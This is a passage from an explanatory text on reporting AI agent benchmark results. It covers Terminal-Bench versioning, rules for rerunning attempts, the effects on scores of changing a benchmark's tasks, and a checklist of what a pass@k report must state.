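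*ThunderSync* (Kang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training agents faster, limits reruns in its evaluations on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 4.0. The researchers may replace an attempt only if a fault in the computing system invalidated it, and the new attempt must use the same task, model and assigned seed. Every rerun stays in the record. If a task remains unavailable, the evaluation counts as incomplete, and the researchers may not drop the task to improve the score. Mistakes by the agent, refusals and attempts that use up their token budget all count as failures.

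Even with this rule, evaluators must still judge what counts as a system fault. An agent that runs out of memory while installing a large software package could have failed because of its own choice or because the machine was too small. Evaluators can limit the problem by classifying such cases before they see any scores and applying the same rule to every model.

From version 4.0, Terminal-Bench uses three-part version numbers to show whether old results remain valid after the benchmark changes. A change in the first number, for example because of new tasks or different resources, means that entrants must rerun the agents. A change in the second means that the agents' existing work only needs regrading with corrected tests, and a change in the third means that old results still stand.

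Scores from different versions of a benchmark aren't comparable. Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 33.8% on the harder Terminal-Bench 3.0. Smaller revisions can also change scores. Version 4.0 dropped two tasks because all the latest models solved them in all five attempts. Removing two solved tasks from a 74-task benchmark would lower a score of 50% to 48.6% with no change in the model. In *Terminal-Bench 3.0*, Shaw (2026) therefore asks developers to cite the exact version when they publish a score.

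### What a report must state

A reader can interpret a pass@k or best-of-k score only if the report gives the following information:

- the benchmark version, the number of tasks, and any tasks left out
- the exact model and scaffold, the temperature or effort setting, and the limits on time, tokens and computing resources
- the number of attempts per task, and what each attempt could see of earlier ones
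- who or what chose the successful attempt, and whether it had access to the hidden tests
- the number of whole runs made, including any that the headline score leaves out
- the rule for rerunning attempts, and how many attempts it affected
- the margin of error, and whether it covers variation between attempts, the choice of tasks or both

Papers should report the number of passes and attempts for each task alongside the score. If the attempts are independent and every task gets the same number, readers can use these counts to calculate pass@k and pass^k for any k up to that number, and to make a paired comparison with any other model that has the same data available.

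For ten runs of the two-group benchmark, this summary might be enough: "Pass@1 was 50.2% on all 500 tasks, averaged over the ten runs we made. The 95% margin is 0.8 points for these tasks and 3.6 points for similar tasks. We reran four attempts after server crashes." The setup and task-level counts could go in an appendix or a data file.
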